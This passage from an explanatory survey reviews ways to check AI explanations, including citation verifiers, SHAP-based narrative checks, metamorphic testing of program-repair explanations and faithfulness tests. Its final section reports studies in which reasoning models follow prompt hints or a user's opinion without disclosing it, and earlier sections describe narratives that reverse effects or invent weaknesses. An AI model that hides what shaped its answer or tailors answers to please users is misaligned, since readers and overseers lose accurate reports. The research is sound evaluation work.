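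Splitting the second sentence in two makes the failure easier to see, because the part about side effects gets 1 and the part about strokes gets 0. But the average still gives both parts equal weight. To catch errors like this one, a developer should also report the lowest grade among the statements the verdict depends on, which here is 0.

Splitting an explanation into sentences also causes problems, because a sentence may not make sense alone. For example, nobody can tell whether a passage supports "it caused few side effects" without knowing what "it" is. Xing and colleagues removed the citations from explanations and had crowdworkers, entailment models and language models judge which sentences should cite a given passage. The language models agreed with the crowdworkers much more than the entailment models did. The researchers attribute this to the entailment models receiving each sentence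 in isolation, while the language models received the whole explanation.

How a study counts unclear cases can greatly change its result. Ahmed and colleagues built a system that writes clinical answers from a database of findings, each linked to a PubMed paper, and they report that its citations supported its claims 99% of the time. GPT-4.1, which had also written the answers, compared 200 claims with the abstracts of the cited papers. It classified 53% of the claims as implied by the abstract, 1% as contradicted, and 46% as neither, and the 99% includes the "neither" group. One of the study's neurologists had separately flagged two of the cited papers as off-topic. Those papers came up seven times in the sample, and GPT-4.1 put all seven cases in the "neither" group, so they count as successes. The drug X trial would probably count as a success too, since an abstract about heart attacks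 doesn't contradict a claim about strokes.

### Strict and lenient verifiers

Even with a fixed definition of support, the result depends on which model applies it. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five automatic verifiers. Each verifier reads a sentence and the passage it cites, then accepts or flags the citation. The researchers first ran the verifiers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had labelled as supported or unsupported.

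| Verifier | Supported citations accepted (recall) | Unsupported citations flagged (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for this task | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's citation judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for testing retrieval systems | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

A verifier's recall is the share of good citations it accepts, which differs from recall in the overlap score. Its specificity is the share of bad citations it flags. Rejected good citations are false alarms, and accepted bad ones are false passes. AttrScore rejected only 10% of the good citations but accepted 46% of the bad ones, while DeBERTa rejected three quarters of the good ones and accepted 3% of the bad ones.

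Goo and colleagues then ran the verifiers on four open-weight models' answers to scientific questions. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the verifier. The low figure comes from answers written without a literature-search system, so the range somewhat exaggerates the verifiers' effect. In a cleaner comparison, three of the verifiers judged the same 300 citations. AttrScore flagged 4.3% as unsupported, GPT-4o 6.7% and DeBERTa 17.7%.

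A strict verifier overstates the share of unsupported citations because most citations are good, so even a modest false alarm rate adds many wrong flags. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 citations are unsupported. A verifier that flags 97% of the bad citations and wrongly rejects 15% of the good ones will flag about 49 bad citations and 143 good ones. It will report that 19% are unsupported when the true figure is 5%. A lenient verifier that flags 54% of the bad citations and rejects 2% of the good ones will report 4.6%, which is close to the true figure only because the 23 bad citations it misses are nearly offset by the 19 good ones it wrongly flags.

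The error rates in the table cannot simply be used to correct the rates found in practice. If DeBERTa had rejected three quarters of the good citations among the 300, it would have flagged far more than 17.7% of the 300, unless nearly all were bad. It must have accepted these citations much more readily than the labelled pairs, presumably because the labelled pairs were harder. People did not label the 300 citations, so we don't know the true rate or which verifier came closest to it.

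The verifiers also disagreed about which citations were bad. For each pair of verifiers, Goo and colleagues divided twice the number of citations that both flagged by the total number of flags from the two. The result was 0.27 to 0.30, compared with 0.90 to 0.96 for the citations they accepted. The published percentages imply that AttrScore flagged 13 citations and GPT-4o flagged 20, with only 5 in common. Differences in strictness alone can't explain this, because if GPT-4o were just stricter, it would also have flagged all 13 of AttrScore's citations. A reviewer who read only the citations flagged by one verifier would miss most of those flagged by the other. Goo and colleagues then set the threshold for flagging from human-labelled examples, which at least makes the rate of missed citations explicit.

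Newer judge models differ in the same way. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on 624 citations in a single long document with many deliberate errors. For example, one sentence claimed that a Taylor series is a finite sum but linked to a textbook page that describes it as infinite. Only 18% of the citations supported their sentence. In judging support, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had similar F1 scores, 0.67 and 0.65. GPT-5.4-mini rejected only 18% of the good citations, compared with 47% for GPT-OSS-120B, but the published scores imply that it passed about 70 bad ones, compared with about 12 for GPT-OSS-120B. A company that wanted to catch bad citations would prefer GPT-OSS-120B, but it couldn't learn this from the F1 scores.

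The labels in this study came mainly from six models, which judged every citation for relevance and support. A human reviewer then checked their decisions and settled the 378 on which they disagreed. Two of the six were also among the eight judges under test. Because the reviewer started from the models' answers, errors that all six shared may have survived in the labels. Leung and colleagues also found that the models disagreed about relevance more than twice as often as about support. To judge relevance, the models had to decide whether the source provided supporting information, so a page on the right topic with the wrong facts, as in the drug X trial example, could reasonably pass or fail.

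### Judging references without opening them

Many judge models see only the explanation and its list of references. Ahmed and colleagues tested how reliable such models' scores are. GPT-4.1 wrote answers to the 36 clinical cases in three ways: from memory, with the text of guidelines and abstracts, and with the researchers' database of findings. Only the answers written with the database contained PubMed identifiers that a reader could look up. Three small judge models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku) then scored all 108 answers from 1 to 5 for how easily a reader could verify them.

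The judges gave the three groups similar average scores, 4.34 for answers from memory, 4.58 for those with source texts and 4.59 for those with the database. Their scores for individual answers agreed no better than chance. The researchers then repeated the test, adding only an audit that listed which identifiers existed in PubMed, the papers' titles and whether the papers were relevant. The averages for the first two groups fell to 1.38 and 1.43, the third group's rose slightly to 4.65, and the judges now agreed closely.

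Ahmed and colleagues conclude that judges without such an audit score how well referenced a text looks. However, the low-scoring answers contained almost no identifiers, so the judges could have seen without a database that there was little to look up. The experiment shows that these judges overlooked missing references, but it is weaker evidence of whether they can recognise fake ones. The second round was also an easy test, because the audit contained most of the answer.

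The audit clearly made the judges agree with one another, but it is less clear that it made them agree with doctors. Three neurologists, who did not know how each answer had been written, rated the answers with the database 0.67 to 1.65 points higher for verifiability than those from memory. The judges had missed this difference in the first round, and with the audit they put it at 3.27 points. Across 72 answers, the correlation between the judges' scores and those of two neurologists was 0.30 without the audit and 0.25 with it. On another set of about 46 answers, rated by a different pair, the correlation with the audit was 0.73.

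An audit of this kind would not catch the drug X error either, because it would list the trial as real and relevant.

### Whether the evidence settles the case

A sentence can have full support from its source and still lead to the wrong verdict. Goo and colleagues checked this by running AttrScore on 843 yes-or-no questions about the conclusions of medical studies. Its judgements of support had almost no relation to the right answers (kappa = 0.02). They had expected this, since AttrScore compares a sentence with a passage and doesn't weigh the evidence as a whole. They leave weighing the whole evidence to future work, including cases where an explanation cites one favourable study and ignores the others.

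Software can test one part of decisiveness, which is whether a cited document is still in force. An explanation may quote a regulation accurately after a newer one has replaced it. Developers often give the judge a record of replacements to help it detect outdated citations, but these records usually have gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested the effect of such gaps using RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. The study took its labels from the publisher's index of which RFC replaced which, so it used no annotators.

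Each test question asked which document specified something on a given date, and the answer cited an RFC that a newer one had replaced. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. Given a correct entry from the record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, but a simple lookup in the record would have caught them all. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as "in force". The table shows how many of these 24 each judge caught.

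| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though it saw the same two abstracts either way. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, helped little. Warning the judges that the record might omit replacements restored the performance of all but Gemma. The result held when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements, though the two halves shared 12 documents.

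The answer format may partly explain why the judges didn't report conflicts between the record and the texts, since it at first gave them no option to do so. When the researchers added one, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, but the other judges rarely or never did.

The warning also brought back false alarms. In 48 other cases, a newer RFC had amended an older one without replacing it, so citing the older one was still correct. Gemini and GPT-5.5 called none of these outdated with the incomplete record, but with the warning they flagged 6 and 8 respectively, the same as with no record. Shah and colleagues suspect that the judges treat a strong resemblance between two documents as a sign that one replaced the other. Some of the false alarms are debatable, because a few of the newer documents introduced a new version of the same protocol, which a reader might reasonably prefer.

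These results suggest running the two checks separately. A lookup in the incomplete record catches the 24 replacements it still lists, and Gemini, reading only the texts, catches 23 of the other 24. Flagging every citation that fails either check would therefore catch 47 of the 48, whereas Gemini caught 25 when it had the incomplete record in its prompt. A person would have to review the handful of false alarms on amended documents. The same approach might work for retracted or superseded medical trials, where lists are also incomplete, but this study didn't test judges on those.

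## Comparing the explanation with a machine-readable record

Sometimes one system makes a decision and a language model only puts it into words. For example, a bank might use a small statistical model to refuse loans and an LLM to write the letters to applicants. If the bank keeps a record of how the small model reached each decision, a program can compare each letter with that record. This tests something close to faithfulness, which nobody can judge from the text alone, but the test is reliable only if the record is accurate and complete.

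The most common record is a table of SHAP values. A SHAP value estimates how far one feature of a case, such as the length of a loan, moved the model's prediction from a baseline, averaged over all combinations of the other features. Its sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction, and its absolute size determines the feature's rank among the reasons.

### Extracting and comparing the claims

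Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, built the method that several later studies use. One LLM receives the four most important features of a case, with their values and SHAP values, and writes a narrative of about ten sentences. A second LLM reads the narrative without seeing the SHAP values. For each feature, it notes the stated value (if there is one), whether the narrative says the feature raised or lowered the prediction, and where the feature comes in the order of importance. An ordinary program compares these notes with the table and calculates three scores:

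value accuracy = values stated correctly ÷ values stated

sign accuracy = features given the right direction ÷ features given a direction

rank accuracy = features given the right rank ÷ features given a rank

Suppose a bank refuses a loan, and positive SHAP values count towards refusal. The bank's letter reads, "The main reason was the 48-month term. Your account balance of 150 euros also counted against you, as did your six years in your current job."

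| Feature | Record | Letter | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan term | 48 months, +0.14 | 48 months, against, 1st | Right | Right | Right |
| Account balance | 150 euros, +0.09 | 150 euros, against, 2nd | Right | Right | Right |
| Time in current job | 6 years, −0.05 | 6 years, against, 3rd | Right | Wrong | Right |

Value and rank accuracy are both 3/3, and sign accuracy is 2/3. The wrong sign would lead the applicant to conclude that six years in one job had hurt the application. If the letter had also put the balance before the loan term, both features would have been out of place and rank accuracy would have fallen to 1/3.

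Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues leave unstated values out of the accuracy calculation, while He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, count them as correct. If a letter gave only one of the three values and got it wrong, its value accuracy would be 0 under the first rule and 2/3 under the second.

High average accuracy can also hide many faulty narratives. In one set of 100 that He and Martens tested, value, sign and rank accuracy were 99.0%, 95.8% and 90.5%, but 30 narratives contained at least one error. An applicant receives only one narrative, so the share of narratives with an error is the more useful figure.

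### Falsehoods that sound right

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five LLMs explain 400 unfavourable predictions about credit, employment and education. Each narrative had to cover the three most important features.

| Model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
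| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

The small models copied most numbers correctly but often made sign errors, meaning they reversed the direction of a feature's effect. In 86% of sign errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. For example, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour in one dataset, but GPT-4o-mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. When all the important features favoured a student, some models invented a weakness, such as past "challenges" for students who had never failed a class.

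Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had seen the same tendency when they reversed the signs in the tables. Their four models restored the original direction for 15% to 31% of features, apparently because the reversed signs implied absurd claims such as "scoring goals hurt the team's chances."

These errors are the best argument for using a program. Someone who reads only the narrative will probably accept a reversed sign, because the false version is more believable than the true one. Someone with the table could catch the error, but would have to check nine details per narrative without assuming any of them from common sense. The program applies the same rule to every case, so expectations about work experience don't affect its result.

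Indirect evidence suggests that people make such slips. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues wrote 60 narratives themselves from SHAP tables, and the pipeline flagged 8. They rechecked those 8 and found that 7 contained mistakes or wording too ambiguous to give a rank or direction. But they were writing narratives rather than checking them, and none of these studies measured how many errors a careful reader with the table would miss.

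### When the extraction is wrong

The comparison is exact, but the extraction step before it can introduce errors. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested their extractor, GPT-4o, on 60 narratives written from tables with shuffled SHAP values, and the pipeline flagged all 60. It raised one false alarm among 53 narratives that they counted as correct. They assumed that 52 of those were correct because the pipeline had passed them, so this test could not show whether the pipeline had missed errors in them. The shuffled tables were also an easy test, because shuffling usually creates several errors and the pipeline had to detect only one to flag a narrative.

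Van den Bulck and colleagues manually checked 100 of their extractions against the narratives and found 94 fully correct. The other six contained three wrong values, one wrong direction, one wrong choice of the top three features and one missed probability.

Extraction errors matter more when the software also uses the results to rewrite the narrative. He and Martens sent each detected error back to the writing model for correction. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, faulty narratives fell from 30 to 3. However, the same extractor guided the revisions and counted the remaining errors, so any error it missed would remain and the narrative would count as correct. He and Martens did not look for such cases, because reading every narrative that passed was impractical. They found false alarms with all five models, often where the wording left the order of importance unclear. Having the five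 models extract separately and vote improved the results for four of them.

### Explainer and verifier pairs

Another design skips the extraction and gives a second LLM both the record and the explanation. Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues tested this with three open-weight models in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026). An "explainer" put records from five explanation methods into words, and a "verifier" from a different model family accepted or rejected each explanation. The verifier checked for contradictions of the record, faulty logic, omissions and invented claims.

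This study has the most thorough human labels of the group. The researchers annotated all 2,119 explanations by hand under a written protocol and settled disagreements by discussion. The errors occurred naturally in the explainers' output.

| Explainer (share of explanations wrong) | Verifier | False passes | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss:20b (22%) | qwen3:30b | 27 of 209 | 18 of 731 | 95% |
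| gpt-oss:20b (22%) | deepseek-r1:14b | 200 of 209 | 23 of 731 | 76% |
| deepseek-r1:14b (33%) | gpt-oss:20b | 53 of 234 | 19 of 486 | 90% |
| deepseek-r1:14b (33%) | qwen3:30b | 51 of 234 | 80 of 486 | 82% |
| qwen3:30b (41%) | gpt-oss:20b | 18 of 188 | 30 of 271 | 90% |
| qwen3:30b (41%) | deepseek-r1:14b | 184 of 188 | 3 of 271 | 59% |

(The paper's text defines false positives and false negatives the other way round from its table. The counts here follow the only reading that fits its error rates.)

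In the best pair, qwen3:30b rejected 182 of the 209 wrong explanations, reducing the share of wrong explanations among those reaching users from 22% to under 4%. The paper's figure of 164 blocked explanations is lower apparently because it excludes 18 to account for false alarms. DeepSeek caught only 9 of the 209 errors, and its 76% accuracy was below the 78% that a verifier would score by accepting everything.

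A verifier's error rates also depend on which model wrote the explanations. Qwen3:30b rejected 2% of gpt-oss's correct explanations but 16% of DeepSeek's. It rejected all the explanations that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, yet accepted 13% and 22% of the natural errors from the two explainers. Artificial errors seem to be easier to spot, which is another reason for caution about the 60 out of 60 result in the shuffled-table test.

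Mermigkis and colleagues also returned 65 faulty explanations to the explainers with the verifier's comments. For each pair, the verifier eventually accepted 63 or 64 of the explanations, but the paper reports no manual review of the revised texts.

### Requiring every number to appear in the record

Software can check a short explanation in a fixed format without a second LLM. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, did this for industrial sensors. When a reading such as a tank level changes unexpectedly, conventional detectors classify the cause as a process change, an instrument failure, data corruption in transit or "undetermined". An LLM then explains the classification in two or three sentences.

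The operator sees the LLM's text if it satisfies six rules, and a standard template otherwise. The text must have the right format, name the cause the detectors identified, assert no other cause, recommend a suitable next step and stay within 80 words. Every number in it must also appear in the supplied facts, allowing for rounding, so "4.2" passes if the facts contain 4.23.

Four models, one of them run through two software frameworks, explained 260 simulated incidents, producing 1,300 explanations. Of these, 1,296 (99.7%) passed the rules, and four failed because of a missing bracket. But the detectors had identified the true cause in only 234 of the 260 incidents. The rules required each explanation to repeat the detectors' decision, so about one in ten accepted explanations justified a decision that missed the true cause.

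Letting the LLMs overrule the detectors would have lowered accuracy. Given the same evidence without the detectors' decisions, the LLMs named the true cause in only 47% to 59% of incidents. The model that corrected the most detector errors, 9 of 26, also disagreed with 89 of the 234 correct decisions.

Klymenko rated 50 accepted explanations by hand and judged 46 faithful to the evidence. Three of the other four described growing noise as a constant bias. Klymenko had built the system and was the only rater, so this figure may be too high. Two explanations in the sample also said that a sensor value had been stuck for 40 seconds, but 40 seconds was the delay between the first alarm and the decision. The automated check accepted the number because it appeared in the facts. An explanation with no measurements passes even more easily, and the smallest model quoted a measurement in only 14% of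 its explanations.

A stricter rule requires each kind of claim to cite a particular kind of evidence. *VERITYGATE* (2026) combines this rule with an exact match for every number. For example, a claim that a fee is worth paying must cite the record's break-even calculation. A similar rule might have caught the 40-second error if the record had labelled that number as a delay.

### Model checking as an oracle

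For some decisions, software can calculate the right answer instead of looking it up. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, apply this to policies, which are rules that choose an action in every situation, or state. A robot crossing slippery ice might follow one. Their method needs a formal model of the environment that gives the probability of every outcome of every action. A program called a probabilistic model checker then works through all the states and computes:

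Q(s, a) = the best possible chance of reaching the goal from state s if the first action is a

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) among the available actions

If the record lists a 70% chance of success for moving right and 40% for moving down, an explanation that calls "down" the best move is wrong, and no reader's opinion is needed to establish that. Similarly, if the recorded value of a state, V(s), is 0, the state is a dead end. Software testers call a source of correct answers like this record an oracle.

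Gross and Spieker asked three LLMs up to ten types of question in seven small environments, including which action was worst and which of two states was safer. They chose states where the questions were likely to be hard. Qwen3.5 scored 0.85 on average, Gemma 4 31B 0.70 and Gemma 3 1B 0.43, while random answers scored 0.51. According to the paper, a stated probability counts as correct only if it equals the computed one, but random guesses scored 0.45 to 0.75 on those questions. The software therefore probably gave partial credit for near misses, so 0.85 may not mean that 85% of answers were exactly right.

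The LLMs answered in a fixed format, so the study did not grade ordinary written explanations. The questions were about the best possible behaviour, but a real policy may choose a poor action for reasons specific to that policy. Gross and Spieker treat these questions as a minimum requirement, since a model that can't tell good actions from bad ones can't reliably explain any policy. They also suggest that the scores indicate how far to trust the same LLMs where no formal model exists. That seems optimistic, because Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on a famous river-crossing puzzle but 0.59 on a scheduling task. The study reports no human validation. People would add little to the computed answers, but they could have judged whether the scores predict the quality of real explanations.

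### What the record does not cover

Narratives usually add reasons that are not in the SHAP table. The table can show that a football team's many fouls lowered its predicted chance of an award, but not that this was because judges dislike aggressive play. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues extracted such assumptions separately and tried to score them by perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Perplexity rose for 42 of the 47 assumptions they altered to be unreasonable. But it did not rise consistently for narratives written from tables with reversed signs, probably because the models that wrote them made even absurd claims sound natural. He and Martens tried the same measure, found it uninformative and dropped it.

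A narrative can also give a cause that the decision system never used. In the education data of Van den Bulck and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini mentioned health for 28% of students in poor health. Nearly half of its health mentions said that health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the prediction did not use health. Such a narrative scores well on value accuracy if it reports the student's health correctly, and the false cause does not affect sign accuracy because health has no SHAP value. The researchers found the problem by counting these mentions separately and reading the narratives.

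Finally, the record may accurately describe a bad prediction. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, studied this with forecasts of a household's electricity use, some wrong by as much as 80%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives from the SHAP values, then acted as readers and guessed the size of each forecast's error. They were right 42% of the time with the SHAP values and the forecasting model's general error statistics, and 39% when they also had a narrative, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate experiment with abnormal inputs, the narratives offered ordinary-sounding reasons for the strange data, which appeared to make the readers worse at flagging unreliable forecasts. No people took part, so the results only hint at how human readers would react.

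## Questioning the model again with changed inputs

Most language models leave no record of how they reached a decision, so software has nothing to compare their explanations with. But software can question the model again and look for contradictions among the answers. Unlike verdict match, which looks for a contradiction within one answer, the checks below need several answers, usually to changed versions of the original question.

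### Repeating the question

The simplest method is to repeat the question unchanged. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) collects several new answers and measures how well they agree with the original. If the model is guessing, its answers will tend to differ. Later methods varied the wording. MetaQA prompts the model to paraphrase its answer and then checks whether each paraphrase holds, while DrHall returns the answer to the model and prompts it to check whether the answer is untrue.

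Asking a model the same question repeatedly exposes guesses but not errors that the model makes consistently. If a model invents the number of patients in the drug X trial, ten new answers will probably contain several different numbers. But if the model has confused heart attacks with strokes, all ten may report that drug X halved the risk of stroke, and the software will find that they agree. Paraphrasing only repeats the mistake in different words.

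Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, tested SelfCheckGPT on explanations from three program-repair systems. These systems use an LLM to write a patch (a change to the code) for a buggy program and to explain what was wrong. SelfCheckGPT caught 38% of the wrong explanations from one system, 11% from another and 9% from the third.

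### How MetaReJ changes the program

Nguyen Tung and colleagues built MetaReJ, an alternative that changes the program rather than the wording. It uses metamorphic testing, a technique for checking software when nobody knows the right output. Testers change the input in a way whose effect on the output they can predict, then check that prediction.

Their main example is JacksonCore-8, a real bug in a Java function that returns text from whichever of several variables holds it. If the text is in a single segment, the function returns that segment without checking whether it is null (has no value). The repair system ReInFix correctly explained that a null check was missing, and its patch fixed the bug. Another system, ThinkRepair, attributed the bug to returning the segment at all. Its patch passed every available test but was wrong.

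MetaReJ first makes variants of the buggy program. For example, rewriting the function with nested if–else blocks changes its appearance but keeps the bug, whereas changing ">=" to ">" in an earlier condition gives it a different bug. MetaReJ has 40 kinds of edit that preserve a program's behaviour and 20 that alter it. It runs the variants to confirm that those with the same bug fail the same tests as the original and those with a different bug fail different ones.

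Next, MetaReJ shows the LLM its original patch and asks it to explain how to fix each variant. It then shows the LLM the original program again and asks whether each new explanation applies to it. The answer should be yes if the variant had the same bug and no if it had a different one. ReInFix answered correctly in both cases. ThinkRepair rejected its explanation for the nested version and accepted its explanation for the version with a different bug.

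Each wrong answer counts as one violation, and "not sure" counts as half:

violation score = violations ÷ number of questions

MetaReJ normally uses five variants of each kind and flags the original explanation if the score is above 0.5. Suppose the LLM rejects two explanations that should apply, accepts three that should not, and is unsure about one. The score is (2 + 3 + 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.55, so MetaReJ flags the original explanation.

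The published prompts contain the original patch but not the original explanation. The score therefore measures how well the LLM understands the bug, and two different explanations of the same patch would get the same score.

### Results on 1,756 explanations

To test MetaReJ, programmers who could see the developer's own fix labelled 1,756 explanations from three systems as correct or incorrect. They judged 1,217 (69%) incorrect.

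| System | Explanations | Share incorrect | Precision | Recall | Correct explanations passed | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 431 | 87.5% | 0.96 | 0.72 | 77% | 0.34 |
| ReInFix | 711 | 57.1% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 91% | 0.43 |
| MORepair | 614 | 70.7% | 0.91 | 0.70 | 72% | 0.39 |

MetaReJ's precision (the share of flagged explanations that were incorrect) averaged 0.92, and its recall (the share of incorrect explanations that it flagged) averaged 0.64. The other figures for MORepair imply a precision of about 0.86, which would lower the average to 0.90. The precision is less impressive than it looks, because a program that flagged every explanation would have averaged 0.72.

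The Matthews correlation corrects for this by using all four possible outcomes:

Matthews correlation = (incorrect flagged × correct passed − false alarms × false passes) ÷ √(all flagged × all passed × all incorrect × all correct)

Matthews correlation is 1 for a perfect check, 0 for a check whose results are unrelated to correctness, and −1 for one that is always wrong. It is useful because a check that flags almost everything can still have high precision. DrHall flagged 98% of ThinkRepair's incorrect explanations but also almost all of the correct ones, and its precision was 0.87 while its Matthews correlation was −0.06. MetaReJ averaged 0.39, which is at the top of the range that Nguyen Tung and colleagues classify as weak on their own scale. Their headline improvement of 333% compares MetaReJ's 0.39 on MORepair with SelfCheckGPT's 0.09.

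These rates imply that MetaReJ passed about 440 incorrect explanations and 450 correct ones. A developer who read only the explanations that passed would find nearly half of them wrong, including more than 70% of those from ThinkRepair. Precision would also fall with a better repair system. If 100 of 1,000 explanations were incorrect and MetaReJ's overall error rates stayed the same, it would flag 64 of those along with about 150 correct ones, for a precision of 0.30. The tested systems used CodeLlama 13B and GPT-4o, so the rate of incorrect explanations from current models may well be closer to this lower rate.

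MetaReJ needs both kinds of variant. It caught only 11% to 31% of incorrect explanations without the variants that had a different bug, and it rejected 55% to 91% of correct ones without the variants that had the same bug. It also did worse when Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, handled the final step of deciding whether each explanation applied. A disagreement between two models could come from either of them, so it is weaker evidence that the original model was confused. MetaReJ groups similar variants and takes one from each group. When the researchers chose variants at random instead, the Matthews correlation fell to between 0.04 and 0.26. The whole process used about 32,000 tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes) per explanation.

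### Why consistent mistakes escape

Nguyen Tung and colleagues found that most of the incorrect explanations MetaReJ missed came from an LLM that repeated the same mistake every time. In one example, Lang-12, a function builds random strings from a list of characters but never checks whether the list is missing or empty. ThinkRepair's explanation was that a condition required two numbers to be zero when one should be enough. It gave the same explanation for a variant with the same bug, then answered that this explanation applied to the original. For a variant without the condition, it gave a different explanation and correctly answered that the new explanation did not apply to the original. Both answers were as expected, so neither raised the violation score.

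MetaReJ's prompts may encourage this, because they tell the LLM that it is in an oral examination and must defend its original repair. The researchers chose this wording so that any contradiction would concern the original repair and not a new one, but it could also lead the LLM to repeat itself. Recall was lowest for ReInFix, which used the strongest of the tested models. Perhaps stronger models make more coherent mistakes, though the three systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

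The method is also hard to use outside programming. For drug X, someone would have to write one version of the trial report that changed only the wording and another in which the trial did measure strokes. Tests can confirm that a program variant has the intended bug, but a cardiologist would have to check that the trial reports had changed as intended.

*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) needs no variants because it derives new questions from the explanation itself. The software breaks the original question and the explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a verb and an object. It then looks for connected statements, which a language model turns into a yes-or-no question with an expected answer. In one example, a Jewish guest donates items at a charity dinner, a Sikh guest hands out flyers, and the question is who is giving. The model chose the Sikh guest,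 although its explanation said that the Jewish guest was giving items. The software generated one question about whether donating items implies giving them, with yes as the expected answer, and another, "Is donating items giving?", with no as the expected answer. These expected answers conflict, and an explanation that contradicts itself does not determine what a consistent model should answer.

Three people rated each question. The best version of the software produced a good question with the right expected answer in 45% of attempts, and no usable output in 30%. The figure for a language model alone was 38%. It rarely failed to produce something, but more than half of its attempts produced poor questions. The study used only 20 starting questions, and the raters judged the new questions rather than the explanations, so the study can't show how many wrong explanations this questioning would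 catch.

### Testing faithfulness by changing the input

Changed inputs can also give evidence about faithfulness, which even an expert cannot judge by reading one explanation. In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues proposed inserting a word into the input and checking whether the prediction changes and whether the explanation mentions the word. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a person named Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why Jordan stayed, a model chooses "to be helpful" over "to take credit". Suppose it chooses "to take credit" when the text says that Jordan secretly stayed late. Because the word "secretly" changed the answer, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it.

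If researchers score only the cases in which the answer changed, a model can pass by mentioning every word in the input. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the correlation, across many cases, between whether the inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. With yes-or-no data, this is again the Matthews correlation, and a model that always or never mentions the word gets no credit.

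Researchers can also delete the parts of the input that the model calls decisive. For one measure, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) asks the model to name the important keywords in its input, deletes them, and tests whether the model recognises that it no longer has enough information. If a model still confidently labels the drug X claim "supported" after the trial is deleted, it did not need the trial for its answer.

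Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models edit a text as little as possible to change their own prediction, then classify the edited text. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points per doubling in size. When asked to identify the key evidence before editing, the models made smaller edits that overlapped more with the words people had marked as evidence, but these edits changed the prediction less often. Someone who judged the edits only by that overlap would have preferred the less faithful explanations.

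### What reasoning models leave out

Another kind of test adds a hint to the prompt. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added suggested answers and other biasing features to prompts and found that models often followed them while giving unrelated reasons. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

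Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress what they have recognised, though the final answers may leave out the hint just because they are short. A user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. The rates also depend on how researchers detect an acknowledgement, since three automatic classifiers gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

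Most of these tests put the hint in the user's message, which probably makes models look more open about what influences their answers than they are in practice. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The hints were signs of the user's opinion, given either in the message or through a tool, such as one that retrieves emails. The study counted only answers that followed the user's opinion on questions where the model had taken no firm position without the hint. It also required the chain of thought to state that the model was tailoring its answer, because a model can mention the user's opinion without disclosing that it is following it.

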